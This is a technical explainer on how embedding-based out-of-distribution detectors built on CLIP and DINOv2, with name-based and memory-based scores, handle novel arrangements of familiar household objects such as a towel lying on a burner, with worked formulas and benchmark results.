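# Whether embedding-based out-of-distribution detectors register novel combinations of familiar household objects

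## What do these detectors compare, and what counts as a novel combination?

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is a rule that flags inputs unlike those a system was designed for or has received before. Robots use these detectors for early warning because software trained on one set of situations can make mistakes in another. For example, a household robot that tidies a kitchen may have recorded a tea towel hanging on a rail, a metre from a gas burner, for months. One evening, the towel is lying on the burner. The towel, rail and burner all appear in thousands of earlier images. Only the towel's position is new, and that position could start a fire. Whether the detector flags the new image depends on which features of the image it compares and what it compares them with.

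These detectors compare embeddings, not pixels. An embedding is a list of numbers, usually several hundred, that a trained encoder produces from an image or text. Similar inputs have embeddings that are close together. Pixels are a poor basis for comparison because nearly every pixel changes when the robot rolls forward a few inches, even though the kitchen stays the same. A good embedding hardly changes. The encoder's training determines which inputs count as similar, and the two encoders that recur in this field were trained on quite different material.

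CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder that OpenAI trained together. For *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), Radford, Kim and colleagues collected 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet, using 500,000 search terms to cover a broad range of subjects. At each training step, the encoders turn a batch of 32,768 images and their 32,768 texts into embeddings of equal length. Training adjusts both encoders so that each image's embedding moves closer to that of its own text and further from those of the other texts in the batch. As a result, a photograph of a towel on a rail ends up near the words that people tend to write beside such photographs. Later encoders use the same basic approach but change the details. According to *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models* (2026), SigLIP treats each image–text pair as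 a separate yes-or-no problem, and SigLIP 2 adds training tasks that improve the features of individual image regions. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) ranks SigLIP 2 well above the original CLIP as the visual front end of a language model. Robot researchers still use the original CLIP. For example, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) includes a small CLIP encoder, without fine-tuning, among its baseline monitors.

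DINOv2 learned from images alone. In *DINOv2* (2023), Oquab, Darcet and colleagues object that captions "only approximate the rich information in images". A caption rarely records, for example, how far a towel hangs from a stove. The team selected 142 million images, mostly by searching 1.2 billion web images for ones similar to those in curated collections. Training uses two copies of the network, a student and a teacher, and the teacher is a running average of the student's earlier versions. The two copies receive different crops of the same image, and the student learns to match the teacher's output. Some patches (small squares of the image) are also hidden from the student, which learns to match the teacher's output for those patches. The trained network produces one embedding for the whole image and one for each patch. A successor, *DINOv3*, came out in 2025, but most of the robot experiments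 relevant to household combinations use CLIP or DINOv2.

### From an embedding to an alarm

A name-based detector compares an image with words. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, define its task as finding images that belong to none of the class names a user supplies, such as "tea towel", "rail" and "burner". A memory-based detector compares the image with the nominal set, a store of images of situations in which the robot is known to work well. For both kinds, "unfamiliar" is relative to the list or the store. A parrot in the kitchen is out of distribution if nobody listed it and the robot never recorded one, even if CLIP was trained on many images of parrots from the internet.

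In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) describe a version of the memory-based detector that later robot work has adopted. Before deployment, the encoder turns each of the $N$ nominal images into an embedding, and the robot stores these embeddings as $e_1, \dots, e_N$. In operation, the encoder turns the current camera image into an embedding $e$. A score function then measures how poorly $e$ matches the stored embeddings, and the detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold.

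The usual measure of a match is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

It equals 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. The two-number embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), for instance, have a cosine similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. The simplest anomaly score takes the best match in the whole store and reverses the sign, so that a higher score means a stranger image:

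$$s_1(e) = -\max_{i}\, \cos(e, e_i)$$

One odd image in the store can spoil this score. If the nominal set happens to include a single blurred frame, every later blur will find a close match. Comparing the new image with its $k$ closest neighbours makes such accidents less likely. With $N_k(e)$ for those neighbours, the averaged form is

$$s_k(e) = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in N_k(e)} \cos(e, e_i)$$

Sinha and colleagues mostly use the five closest neighbours. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022), which made the approach popular for image classifiers, uses only the distance to the $k$-th neighbour. The method first scales every embedding to length 1, so Euclidean distance and cosine similarity rank neighbours identically, because the squared distance equals $2 - 2\cos(a,b)$.

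Nearest-neighbour scores treat every direction in the embedding space alike. The Mahalanobis distance does not. It summarises the nominal set by its mean $\mu$ and its covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how far the stored embeddings spread in each direction:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i e_i, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (e_i-\mu)(e_i-\mu)^{\top}$$

$$d^2(e) = (e-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(e-\mu)$$

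Multiplying by the inverse of $\Sigma$ shrinks differences along directions in which normal images vary a lot and magnifies differences along the others. Suppose that daylight moves the embeddings along one direction with a standard deviation of 0.2, while along another their standard deviation is only 0.02. A shift of 0.1 adds (0.1/0.2)² = 0.25 to the squared distance in the first direction and (0.1/0.02)² = 25 in the second.

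*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) applies this distance to the internal features of neural networks. The method computes a mean for each object class and one covariance matrix for all classes, then scores an image by its distance to the nearest class mean. A robot's nominal set usually has no class labels, so Sinha and colleagues fit a single mean and covariance to the whole store.

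That simplification can make an unfamiliar image look familiar. If the store holds images of bright mornings and dark evenings, the mean falls between them, and an image unlike either can lie close to it. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), which concerns humanoid robots in shops, fits several such clouds to embeddings of the robot's own state and measures the distance to the nearest. $\Sigma$ also has no inverse when the store has fewer images than the embedding has numbers, as may well happen in a newly mapped home. Müller and Hein (2025) add in *Mahalanobis++* that in many encoders the length of the embedding varies far more than the method assumes, which distorts the distance. To correct this, they scale all embeddings to length 1 before computing anything.

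Any of these scores can apply to whole images or to patches. *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (Ronecker, Foutter and colleagues, 2025) cuts each driving scene into 256 patches of 14 by 14 pixels and compares patch with patch, so it can locate what caused the alarm. The response to an alarm is a separate design choice. The manipulation robot in *Adapting by Analogy* (2025) asks a human expert for instructions when the current image poorly matches its stored examples.

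### Setting the threshold and counting errors

A detector needs a threshold above which a score counts as anomalous, and designers usually have only normal images with which to set it. Sinha and colleagues use a leave-one-out procedure. They remove each normal image from the store in turn and score it against the rest, because an image left in the store would match itself perfectly. They then sort the scores and set the threshold at the value that a chosen share of them, often 95%, does not exceed.

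With 200 nominal images, the threshold is the 190th lowest score, and ten of the images score above it. A new image taken in the same kitchen, under the same range of conditions, should be about equally likely to land at any rank among the 200. Its chance of scoring above the threshold is therefore 11 in 201, which gives a false alarm rate of roughly 5%. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) sets its threshold from a sorted list of distances in the same way, for whatever false alarm rate the user selects.

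The procedure can fail unnoticed when the images come from video. A frame recorded a tenth of a second earlier is almost a copy, so each removed image still has a near-perfect match among those that remain. The threshold then comes out far too low, and the detector raises alarms on the next ordinary morning. Ronecker and colleagues therefore remove the whole recording that an image belongs to. In a home, this would probably mean leaving out a whole day.

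The 5% false alarm rate is also per image. Sinha and colleagues run their monitor on a drone at about ten images a second, so a 5% rate means a false alarm every two seconds on average, although in practice the alarms would come in clusters. A household would want a threshold closer to the 99.9th percentile. Estimating that takes at least a thousand nominal images, preferably from many different days, and a towel on a burner would then need a higher anomaly score to be flagged. The procedure sets the threshold without using any anomalous images, so it controls the false alarm rate but not the detection rate.

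Once anomalies are available for testing, a detector can be judged by its true positive rate, the share of anomalies it flags, and its false positive rate, the share of normal inputs it flags. Suppose five normal images have anomaly scores of 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.14 and 0.22, and four anomalies have scores of 0.09, 0.16, 0.25 and 0.31. (Adding 1 to the negative cosine makes the scores positive without changing their order.) A threshold of 0.15 catches three of the four anomalies, a true positive rate of 75%, and wrongly flags one of the five normal images, a false positive rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.23 removes the false alarm but misses a second anomaly.

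AUROC, the area under the curve that plots one rate against the other, does not depend on a choice of threshold. It equals the chance that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal input. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of an anomaly and a normal input, and the anomaly scores higher in 16 of them, so the AUROC is 0.8. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A detector with a respectable AUROC can still work poorly as an alarm. At a threshold of 0.23, the example detector flags no normal images but misses half the anomalies.

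Published detection rates need care when compared, because much of the image-classification literature counts normal inputs as positives, while the robotics convention counts anomalies as positives. For example, *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines FPR@95 as the share of anomalies that pass as normal when the detector accepts 95% of normal inputs. An FPR@95 of 30% is therefore a true positive rate of 70% at a false positive rate of 5% in the robotics convention. AUROC is the same under either convention.

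### Kinds of novelty

"Unlike past experience" covers changes that have little to do with one another. The same kitchen can supply an example of each.

| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
| Unseen category | A parrot sits on the worktop |
| Texture or lighting | The family buys a striped towel, or low evening sun falls across the stove |
| Scene | The robot starts work in a neighbour's kitchen |
| Co-occurrence | The hair dryer from the bathroom lies beside the kitchen sink |
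| Arrangement of the same objects | The towel lies on the burner instead of hanging on its rail |
| Count, or a missing item | Two kettles stand where there was always one, or the smoke alarm is gone from the ceiling |
| Object state | The oven door hangs open, or the burner is lit with no pan on it |

The last four rows are novel combinations, in which every object is familiar but the co-occurrence, arrangement, count or state is new. The category has no sharp boundary, because a change of state can also change how an object looks. A lit burner, for example, is partly a new texture if no earlier image contains a blue flame.

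The field's standard terms don't fit novel combinations of familiar objects well. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) divides changes into semantic shift, such as the arrival of new classes, and covariate shift, such as a change of style or domain. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as independent axes and defines covariate shift as a change in other features while the categories stay the same. Read literally, that definition counts both a towel on a burner and nightfall as covariate shift.

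In *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023) discuss Tesla cars that reacted to unlit traffic lights on the back of a truck and to pictures of stop signs on billboards. They argue that a better object detector would not have helped, because those really were traffic lights and stop signs. They use the term "semantic anomaly" for unusual combinations of individually familiar observations that mislead a system in this way. The term is narrower than "novel combination" because it implies that something is wrong, whereas a towel draped over a chair for the first time is new but harmless. A memory-based detector measures only newness, so Sinha and colleagues pass each alarm to a slower language model that judges whether it matters. The detector can also miss familiar dangers. If the family often drops towels on the cold stove and those images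 are in the nominal set, it is unlikely to flag a towel there, however dangerous it is.

Tests of robot control make some of the same distinctions. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) lists 22 kinds of change, with separate entries for image effects such as lighting, for object poses and for new objects. *Nexus-VLA* (2026) has one set of trials with the same objects in new relative positions and another with an unseen object, and *Semantic Anchoring for Robotic Action Representations* (2026) includes trials that pair familiar objects in ways absent from training. But these tests measure whether the robot still completes its task. A robot may well succeed in an arrangement that a detector should flag, so their success rates cannot substitute for detection rates.

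### What an alarm would have to show

If the detector raises an alarm when the towel lies on the burner, that alone would not show that it registered the combination. It could be responding to the bare rail, the crumpled shape of the towel, or the blue cloth covering the black iron. A fairer test needs a nominal set in which towels have also lain on the worktop and pans have stood on both the worktop and the burner, but no towel has ever lain on the burner. The test then swaps a towel on the worktop with a pan on the burner.

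A detector can register a novel combination only if the embedding encodes how the objects are combined. If the encoder produces practically the same numbers for "towel on burner, pan on worktop" as for "pan on burner, towel on worktop", no rule applied afterwards can tell them apart. Recording which position or property belongs to which object is called binding, and neither CLIP's training nor DINOv2's explicitly requires it.

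An embedding may contain information about a novel combination, such as a towel on a burner, that barely affects the detector's score. If two embeddings of length 1 differ by a vector of length 0.1, their cosine similarity is 0.995, compared with 1 for identical embeddings. A classifier trained on labelled examples of towels on burners could pick out that difference, whereas a nearest-neighbour score adds it to everything else that has changed in the image.

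Like a new combination of objects, everyday changes such as sunlight, a moved chair or a passing child lower an image's cosine similarity to its nearest stored neighbour. If the alarm threshold is set at a drop of 0.02 to allow for these changes, a new combination that lowers similarity by 0.005 will not trigger an alarm on its own.

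## Can a detector that scores images against object names flag a new combination?

For a name-based detector, an image is OOD only if it belongs to none of the listed class names. The towel on the burner therefore counts as in-distribution, because "tea towel" and "burner" are both on the list, and a benchmark that follows this definition would record an alarm as a mistake. Miyai and colleagues explain in their survey that the field moved to a definition based on names because CLIP learned from so much of the internet that its training data no longer mark a useful boundary. According to *NegRefine* (2025), such a detector has the image, the names and CLIP to work with. None of these contains information about where a particular family keeps its towels.

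Even under this definition, an odd arrangement might weaken the match between the image and the object names. The detector would then usefully flag the image, although it was not designed to. Whether this happens depends on how the score is calculated.

### Maximum Concept Matching

Most later name-based detectors build on Maximum Concept Matching (MCM), which Ming, Cai and colleagues introduced in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (2022). MCM first puts each of the $K$ names into a sentence, such as "this is a photo of a tea towel", and CLIP's text encoder turns the sentence into an embedding $t_i$. The image encoder turns the camera image into an embedding $e$. MCM then computes the cosine similarity $s_i = \cos(e, t_i)$ for every name and converts the $K$ similarities into shares that add up to 1. The largest share is the score:

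$$S_{\text{MCM}}(e) = \max_i \frac{\exp(s_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(s_j/\tau)}$$

A high score indicates a familiar image, so the detector flags an image when its score falls below a threshold. The temperature $\tau$ controls how much small differences between the cosines affect the score, and a low temperature amplifies them.

Suppose the list is towel, burner, kettle and chair. A photograph of a towel and a burner might have cosines of 0.27, 0.26, 0.18 and 0.17 with these names (all the cosines in these examples are invented). At a temperature of 0.01, the burner's weight is $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37, times the towel's, and the other two weights are negligible. The score is 1/1.37, or about 0.73. A photograph of only the towel might have cosines of 0.29, 0.19, 0.18 and 0.17, which give a score of 0.9999.

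The image with two objects looks less familiar because both are on the list and share the total between them. They would also share it if the towel were hanging on its rail beside the stove, so the lower score is not a response to the towel's dangerous position. If the towel lies flat across the burner and hides it, the image's cosine similarity to "burner" will probably drop and the score will rise, which makes the dangerous scene look more normal than the safe one.

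Ming and colleagues do not use a temperature of 0.01. They set it to 1 in nearly all their experiments, and this changes what the score measures. At a temperature of 1, the two photographs score 0.263 and 0.271, where the lowest possible score with four names is 0.25. The score is then close to

$$S_{\text{MCM}}(e) \approx \frac{1}{K}\left(1 + s_{\max} - \bar{s}\right)$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average of the $K$ cosines. In other words, it measures how far the best name stands above the average name, whereas at 0.01 it mostly measures how far the best name stands above the runner-up. The difference can reverse a ranking. Take a photograph of a parrot, which is not on the list, with cosines of 0.21, 0.18, 0.17 and 0.17. At 0.01 it scores 0.92 and looks more familiar than the towel and burner at 0.73. At 1 it scores 0.257, below their 0.263, which is the right order for a detector of unlisted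 objects.

The higher temperature also reduced the share of missed anomalies by 22.6 percentage points compared with using the largest cosine alone, in a test with 100 ImageNet categories as the list and wildlife photographs as the anomalies. Ming and colleagues prove that the softmax does not increase this share as long as the temperature exceeds a bound, which they estimate at 0.65 for this experiment. The proof assumes that on an OOD image, all the names except the best one fit about equally badly, meaning that on average they trail the second-best name by less than a margin that Ming and colleagues put at about 0.03. The parrot meets this assumption, but the guarantee does not cover images like the towel on the burner, because "burner" matches the image well and the remaining names trail it by about 0.06 on average.

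### A learned "no", negative words and local matching

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CLIPN for Zero-Shot OOD Detection*, observe that CLIP handles negation badly. Given a photograph of a dog, it does not reliably reject "a photo without a dog". Their system, CLIPN, adds a second text encoder for negated sentences. During training, the negated version of an image's own caption counts as a mismatch, and the negated versions of other images' captions count as matches. One of CLIPN's two decision rules finds the best-fitting name and then checks whether its negated version fits better. The other uses the negated texts to shrink each name's probability and creates a probability for an extra class of unknown things.

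This helps with objects that resemble a listed one. A bath mat might match "tea towel" better than any other name, and CLIPN can use the "no" text to reject that match. With the towel on the burner, CLIPN has no false match to reject, because both objects are present and it checks each name separately.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, extend the list instead. Their method, NegLabel, takes nouns and adjectives from the dictionary database WordNet, measures how close each word lies to the user's names and keeps the 10,000 most distant ones as negative labels. The score is the listed names' share of the total, where $\tilde{s}_j$ is the image's cosine with the $j$-th negative label:

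$$S_{\text{neg}}(e) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K} \exp(s_i/\tau)}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} \exp(s_i/\tau) + \sum_{j=1}^{M} \exp(\tilde{s}_j/\tau)}$$

The temperature here is 0.01 because cosines between images and texts in CLIP span a narrow range. Jiang and colleagues give typical values of 0.3 for a matching pair and 0.1 for a mismatched one. By default, they split the negative labels into groups of 100, score the image against each group and average the results. AUROC on the standard ImageNet test is 0.920 with 10,000 randomly chosen words as negative labels and 0.942 with the selected ones. It falls to 0.927 with 50,000 selected words, as less distant words enter the list.

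The numerator adds up all the listed names so that confusion between two of them, such as a husky and a malamute, does not lower the score. In the kitchen example, this removes even MCM's accidental sensitivity. If every negative label in a group of 100 has a cosine of 0.15, the photograph of the towel and burner scores 0.9996 and the one of the towel alone scores 0.9999, because both listed objects now add to the numerator. *NegAS* (2026) applies negative labels to object detectors, which draw a box around each object, and has a language model propose the candidate words. It also selects words that are far from the listed names, and a word such as "walrus" is no better at describing a misplaced towel.

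A household image usually contains many objects, and Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *GL-MCM*, address this case directly. They point out that MCM assumes one central object. If a photograph of a stretcher also contains several people, the people contaminate the embedding of the whole image, and MCM may reject a photograph that shows a listed object. GL-MCM therefore adds a local score. It projects each of the 196 patch embeddings $e_p$ into the space that CLIP shares between images and texts, applies MCM to each, and takes the best result:

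$$S_{\text{GL}}(e) = S_{\text{MCM}}(e) + \lambda \max_p S_{\text{MCM}}(e_p)$$

The weight $\lambda$ is 0.5 for ImageNet and 1 for photographs with several objects. On the MS-COCO images, each of which shows one listed category and at least one unlisted category, average AUROC rises from 0.856 to 0.879. Accepting such an image is correct in that test, so a detector with these settings is meant to accept a kitchen with a parrot in it as long as a listed kettle is also in view. A user can lower $\lambda$ to make the detector stricter about unlisted objects, but no value of $\lambda$ makes it stricter about arrangement, because shuffling the 196 patch embeddings would leave the maximum unchanged.

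None of these variants contains a term for a relation between two objects. Each score depends only on cosines between an image or patch embedding and the embeddings of separate names. The widely used CLIP-B/16 model produces 512-dimensional embeddings, and 50 names span at most 50 of those dimensions. If moving the towel from the rail to the burner shifts the embedding only in the remaining dimensions, the 50 cosines keep their proportions and the MCM score hardly changes. Using 10,000 negative labels leaves few directions that affect none of the matches. But the move would then slightly raise or lower the match with thousands of unrelated words, and there is no reason to expect the net effect to push the score towards an alarm.

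### What the benchmarks contain

The standard test uses ImageNet's 1,000 categories as the list of object names. The anomalies come from four other collections, iNaturalist (plants and animals), SUN and Places (scenes) and Textures (surface patterns). In the comparison by Jiang and colleagues, MCM has an average AUROC of 0.908, CLIPN 0.931 and NegLabel 0.942. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of normal images, MCM detects 56% of the anomalies, CLIPN 69% and NegLabel 75%.

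These are good results for detecting unlisted categories, but they give no information about combinations. The anomalies in this test are images of things like orchids, ballrooms and woven fabric. No image is labelled an anomaly for showing listed objects in unusual places. A detector that responded to arrangement would not score higher on this benchmark, and it might score lower if it flagged ImageNet photographs that happened to show something odd, such as a cat in a washbasin.

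Some tests use anomalies that are more like the normal images. Ming and colleagues built one from similar categories, such as dogs, which were on the list, and wolves, which were not. MCM still scored 0.987. They also ran a test on bird photographs in which the anomalies had the same background but a different object, such as a boat on the water instead of a bird. MCM scored 0.984. This test is a little closer to the household case because only the object is changed and the setting is familiar, but "boat" was not on the list.

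Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the usual benchmarks have become so easy that they no longer separate good methods from bad ones. Their ImageNet-X divides ImageNet's 1,000 categories between the list and the anomalies so that close relatives are on opposite sides, with a dalmatian as normal, for example, and a Great Pyrenees as an anomaly. ImageNet-FS-X keeps this division and adds drawings, blurred or noisy images and newly collected photographs to both sides. Two further tests use wildlife-camera photographs (iWildCam), where the anomalies are unlisted species and empty frames, and satellite images (FMoW), where they are unlisted types of building and land use. The table gives AUROC for the methods described above and for NegPrompt, which learns its negative prompts from 16 sample images per class.

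| Method | Usual test | ImageNet-X | ImageNet-FS-X | Wildlife cameras | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 0.905 | 0.743 | 0.688 | 0.764 | 0.528 |
| GL-MCM | 0.921 | 0.754 | 0.708 | 0.725 | 0.529 |
| NegLabel | 0.948 | 0.722 | 0.685 | 0.787 | 0.537 |
| CLIPN | 0.938 | 0.771 | 0.698 | 0.616 | 0.559 |
| NegPrompt | 0.927 | 0.810 | 0.751 | 0.576 | 0.563 |

The ranking of the five methods depends on the test. NegLabel leads on the usual test but comes last on ImageNet-X, where NegPrompt does best. NegPrompt is worst on the wildlife cameras, which are probably the most relevant test for a home because they also stay pointed at the same place for months. NegLabel leads there too, but CLIPN drops from second on the usual test to fourth, and plain MCM rises from last to second. Every method is close to guessing on the satellite images. All of these anomalies are still new categories,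 a kind of novelty that a list of names can in principle express.

### New category or changed appearance?

Every method also does worse on ImageNet-FS-X than on ImageNet-X. Both tests divide the categories in the same way, but the images in ImageNet-FS-X vary more in style and quality. Jiang and colleagues report that NegLabel is much more robust to such changes than MCM. In the table, NegLabel's score drops by 0.037 and MCM's by 0.055.

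Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, tried to separate changes in category from changes in style. They chose 637 categories that are clearly absent from ImageNet's 1,000 but come from the same parent collection, so that the 31,807 photographs would differ from ImageNet's in category but as little as possible in style. Using 13 convolutional image classifiers, they then compared how nine detectors handled these photographs and drawings, sketches and corrupted images of the familiar categories.

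The detectors reacted more strongly to appearance than to new categories. When the task was to distinguish ordinary photographs of new categories from sketches of familiar ones, a nearest-neighbour score reached an AUROC of only 0.263, meaning that it rated the sketch as less familiar than the photograph in about 74% of pairs. The Mahalanobis distance scored 0.307, and the simplest method, the classifier's own top probability, scored 0.464. In another example, Yang and colleagues zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich. The classifier remained 98% confident that it was an ostrich, but one detector's score fell. It had rated the original image as more familiar than 99% of the new-category photographs, and it rated the zoomed image as more familiar than only 61.6% of them.

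These classifiers learned from ImageNet labels, not captions, so the figures do not apply directly to CLIP. The results of Noda and colleagues suggest that CLIP-based detectors have the same weakness to a lesser degree. A detector that flags the towel on the burner could therefore be responding to crumpled cloth seen from close up, and might well also flag a towel on its rail when the robot approaches it.

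### Adding the combination to the list

The obvious fix is to add "a towel on a burner" as a negative label and raise an alarm when the image matches it, but somebody has to think of the combination in advance. Fifty objects give 50 × 49 = 2,450 ordered pairs for the word "on" alone, most of them harmless. A language model could list the pairs and pick the dangerous ones, so the length of the list is perhaps not the main obstacle. The fix also requires CLIP to distinguish a towel on a burner from a towel beside one.

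Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that this difficulty lies in the geometry and that more training cannot remove it. They assume a simplified world in which every object has one representative image and one text, no object is a subtype of another, and there are no more objects than the embedding has dimensions. All embeddings have length 1, and cosine similarity measures every match. They also assume that the encoders put each image and text in the ideal place if such a place exists. They reason that if the requirements conflict even under these assumptions, they will also conflict in the real world.

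They list four requirements: images must match the names of the objects in them, properties must stay attached to the right objects, different spatial arrangements must have suitably different embeddings, and negated texts must behave like negations. They state in the abstract that no two of these are compatible, but they argue only that object matching is incompatible with each of the other three.

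The first step concerns an image of two objects, $x$ and $y$. Kang and colleagues look for the embedding that is as close as possible to those of $x$ and $y$ alone and as far as possible from all others. If the embeddings of all objects roughly cancel out when added together, the best position is the sum of the two, scaled to length 1:

$$\mathbf{i}(x,y) = \frac{\mathbf{i}(x)+\mathbf{i}(y)}{\|\mathbf{i}(x)+\mathbf{i}(y)\|}$$

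Next they add properties. A red towel should stay close to other towels and move slightly towards the word "red", so its embedding is mostly $\mathbf{i}(x)$ plus a small multiple of the text embedding $\mathbf{t}(a)$. The same holds for a blue pan. Adding the two gives

$$\mathbf{i}(x_a,y_b) \propto (1-\delta)\big(\mathbf{i}(x)+\mathbf{i}(y)\big) + p\,\mathbf{t}(a) + q\,\mathbf{t}(b)$$

where $\delta$, $p$ and $q$ are small numbers. A blue towel and a red pan give exactly the same sum, so the embedding has lost the binding.

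For spatial arrangement, Kang and colleagues consider three images. The first has its objects in the same location in the frame as the second and in the same left–right order as the third, so it should be more similar to both than to an unrelated arrangement. They derive that the extra similarity to one is always the negative of the extra similarity to the other, so they cannot both be positive. For negation, they derive that the embedding of "not a towel" must point in the opposite direction to that of "a towel". But reversing two embeddings leaves the cosine between them unchanged, so "not a towel" and "not a pan" would be no closer than "a towel" and "a pan", although they should be, since both negations are true of almost everything.

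The sum in the first step shows how the repair could fail. Suppose that CLIP's embedding of "a towel on a burner" is the scaled sum of the embeddings of "towel" and "burner", which have a cosine of 0.7 with each other. An image with cosines of 0.27 and 0.26 to the separate words then has a cosine of (0.27 + 0.26)/1.84, or about 0.29, to the phrase. The phrase scores higher than either word and takes about 80% of the total at a temperature of 0.01. The same happens for any image with those two cosines, even if the towel is hanging safely on its rail, so the detector would raise an alarm each time the robot looked at the stove.

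The impossibility claim is stronger than the argument supports. Object matching only requires an image of a towel and a burner to be closer to "towel" than to, say, "chair". Many positions satisfy this requirement, and the sum is the one that satisfies it best. Suppose each object has its own direction, at right angles to the others, and each arrangement adds a component of length 0.1 in a further direction. Objects still match their names, and two arrangements of the same objects now have different embeddings, with a cosine similarity of 0.99. So an embedding can record the arrangement, but if it also has to keep images of the same objects close together, the arrangement can only change a cosine slightly. For an alarm, this is nearly as bad as not recording the arrangement, because everyday changes in light or viewpoint can easily hide the difference.

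Kang and colleagues' own remedy leaves CLIP unchanged and replaces the final comparison. They keep the embeddings of every image patch and every word piece in the text, and compute the cosine between each patch and each word piece. This produces a grid of 30 rows by 197 columns, whose columns preserve where things are in the image. They give the rows for words such as "above" a fixed random pattern, because CLIP's embeddings of these words carry little visual information. They then train a small network with two convolutional layers on about 20,000 examples to judge from the grid whether the text and image match.

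On WhatsUp, a test of spatial captions where guessing scores 25%, the remedy raises accuracy from 30.5% for the underlying CLIP model to 63.7%. On a set of everyday photographs where guessing scores 50%, it raises accuracy from 48.9% to 72.4%. CLIP fine-tuned on the synthetic version of the training data scored 25.5% on WhatsUp, which supports the view that the single cosine is a large part of the problem. The remedy also weakens plain object recognition, reducing accuracy on a set of 102 kinds of flower from 67.7% to 43.7%.

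The grid follows the flat layout of the image, so Kang and colleagues treat "behind" and "above" as the same relation. A towel on a rail behind a stove burner and a towel held above the flame would receive the same description. The network also still needs a sentence to compare with the image. It was tested on choosing between captions, so its false alarm rate in a home is unknown.

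## Does an image embedding record which object is where?

A memory-based detector compares images with each other and uses no captions, so CLIP's difficulties with sentences affect it only if the image embedding has the same fault. Many researchers suspect that it does, and that CLIP represents a scene as a "bag of words", an unordered list of its objects and properties. The kitchen would then be represented as towel, rail, burner, pan, blue and black, and moving the towel onto the burner would not change the embedding.

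### The caption-swapping test

Most of the evidence for this charge comes from tests with captions. The tester gives CLIP an image of, say, an orange square and a blue triangle, with the correct caption and one that swaps the colours. CLIP's choice is the caption with the higher cosine similarity to the image. In *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) repeated this test, which they credit to Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), on three sets of computer-generated scenes with two objects each. CLEVR shows coloured cubes, spheres and cylinders on a plain background, PUG:SPAR shows animals with unusual colours or surfaces, and PUG:SPARE is their own extension of PUG:SPAR. CLIP picked the correct caption 56% of the time on CLEVR, 51% on PUG:SPAR and 50% on PUG:SPARE, where guessing gives 50%.

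*Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (2022) had reached a similar conclusion. CLIP did well on single objects such as a red cube, but the best results were essentially at chance in the settings that required binding. Koishigarina and colleagues consider one form of the test in that study unfair because its captions mention only one of the two objects, whereas CLIP learned to match captions to whole images. CLIP also fails their own version, in which the captions describe both objects.

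This failure could occur because the image embedding contains no information about which colour belongs to which object, or because it contains that information in a form that isn't aligned with the text embedding. Only the first problem would prevent a memory-based detector from detecting new pairings of colour and object.

### What linear probes recover

Koishigarina and colleagues separated the two by training linear probes on the image embeddings, without the text encoder. A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies the numbers in an embedding by learned weights and adds them up, while the encoder stays fixed. Each kind of object had its own probe, so the one for cubes had to predict the cube's colour whatever else was in the scene. On test scenes, the probes were right 96% of the time on CLEVR, 99% on PUG:SPAR and 95% on PUG:SPARE. The PUG:SPAR result is the weakest evidence because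 the animal on the left is always blue or grassy and the one on the right is always red or stony, so a probe can rely on position, a shortcut that PUG:SPARE removes.

A probe can also score above chance when the embedding doesn't bind colours to objects. If an embedding only listed the two colours in a CLEVR scene, picking one at random would be right about 56% of the time, since both objects have the same colour in one scene out of eight. Koishigarina and colleagues trained an encoder to produce roughly this kind of embedding by rewarding it only for identifying which colours were present, not which object had which colour. Probes on its image embeddings reached 66%. Probes on the real CLIP's image embeddings scored 30 points higher, which is good evidence that those embeddings are more than a bag of words.

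The probe's accuracy on CLEVR images falls from about 90% with two objects to around 60% in the most crowded scenes, which have up to ten. The scoring is strict, because a scene with three cubes counts as correct only if the probe predicts all three colours. The drop still matters for household scenes, since a kitchen worktop can easily hold ten objects.

The experiment most similar to out-of-distribution detection is a visual search task. Each image contains many green spheres and red cubes, and half of the images also contain a single red sphere. Because every image has other red objects and other spheres, only the combination of colour and shape distinguishes the odd object. A linear classifier trained on 800 images for each number of objects stayed above 80% accuracy with up to 35 objects, and it did similarly well on a version with coloured letters. Matching images to captions with CLIP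 stayed at chance, as did a classifier on an encoder with random weights. But the successful classifier was trained with labelled examples of images containing a red sphere, whereas a household detector has no labelled examples of the combination it is supposed to catch.

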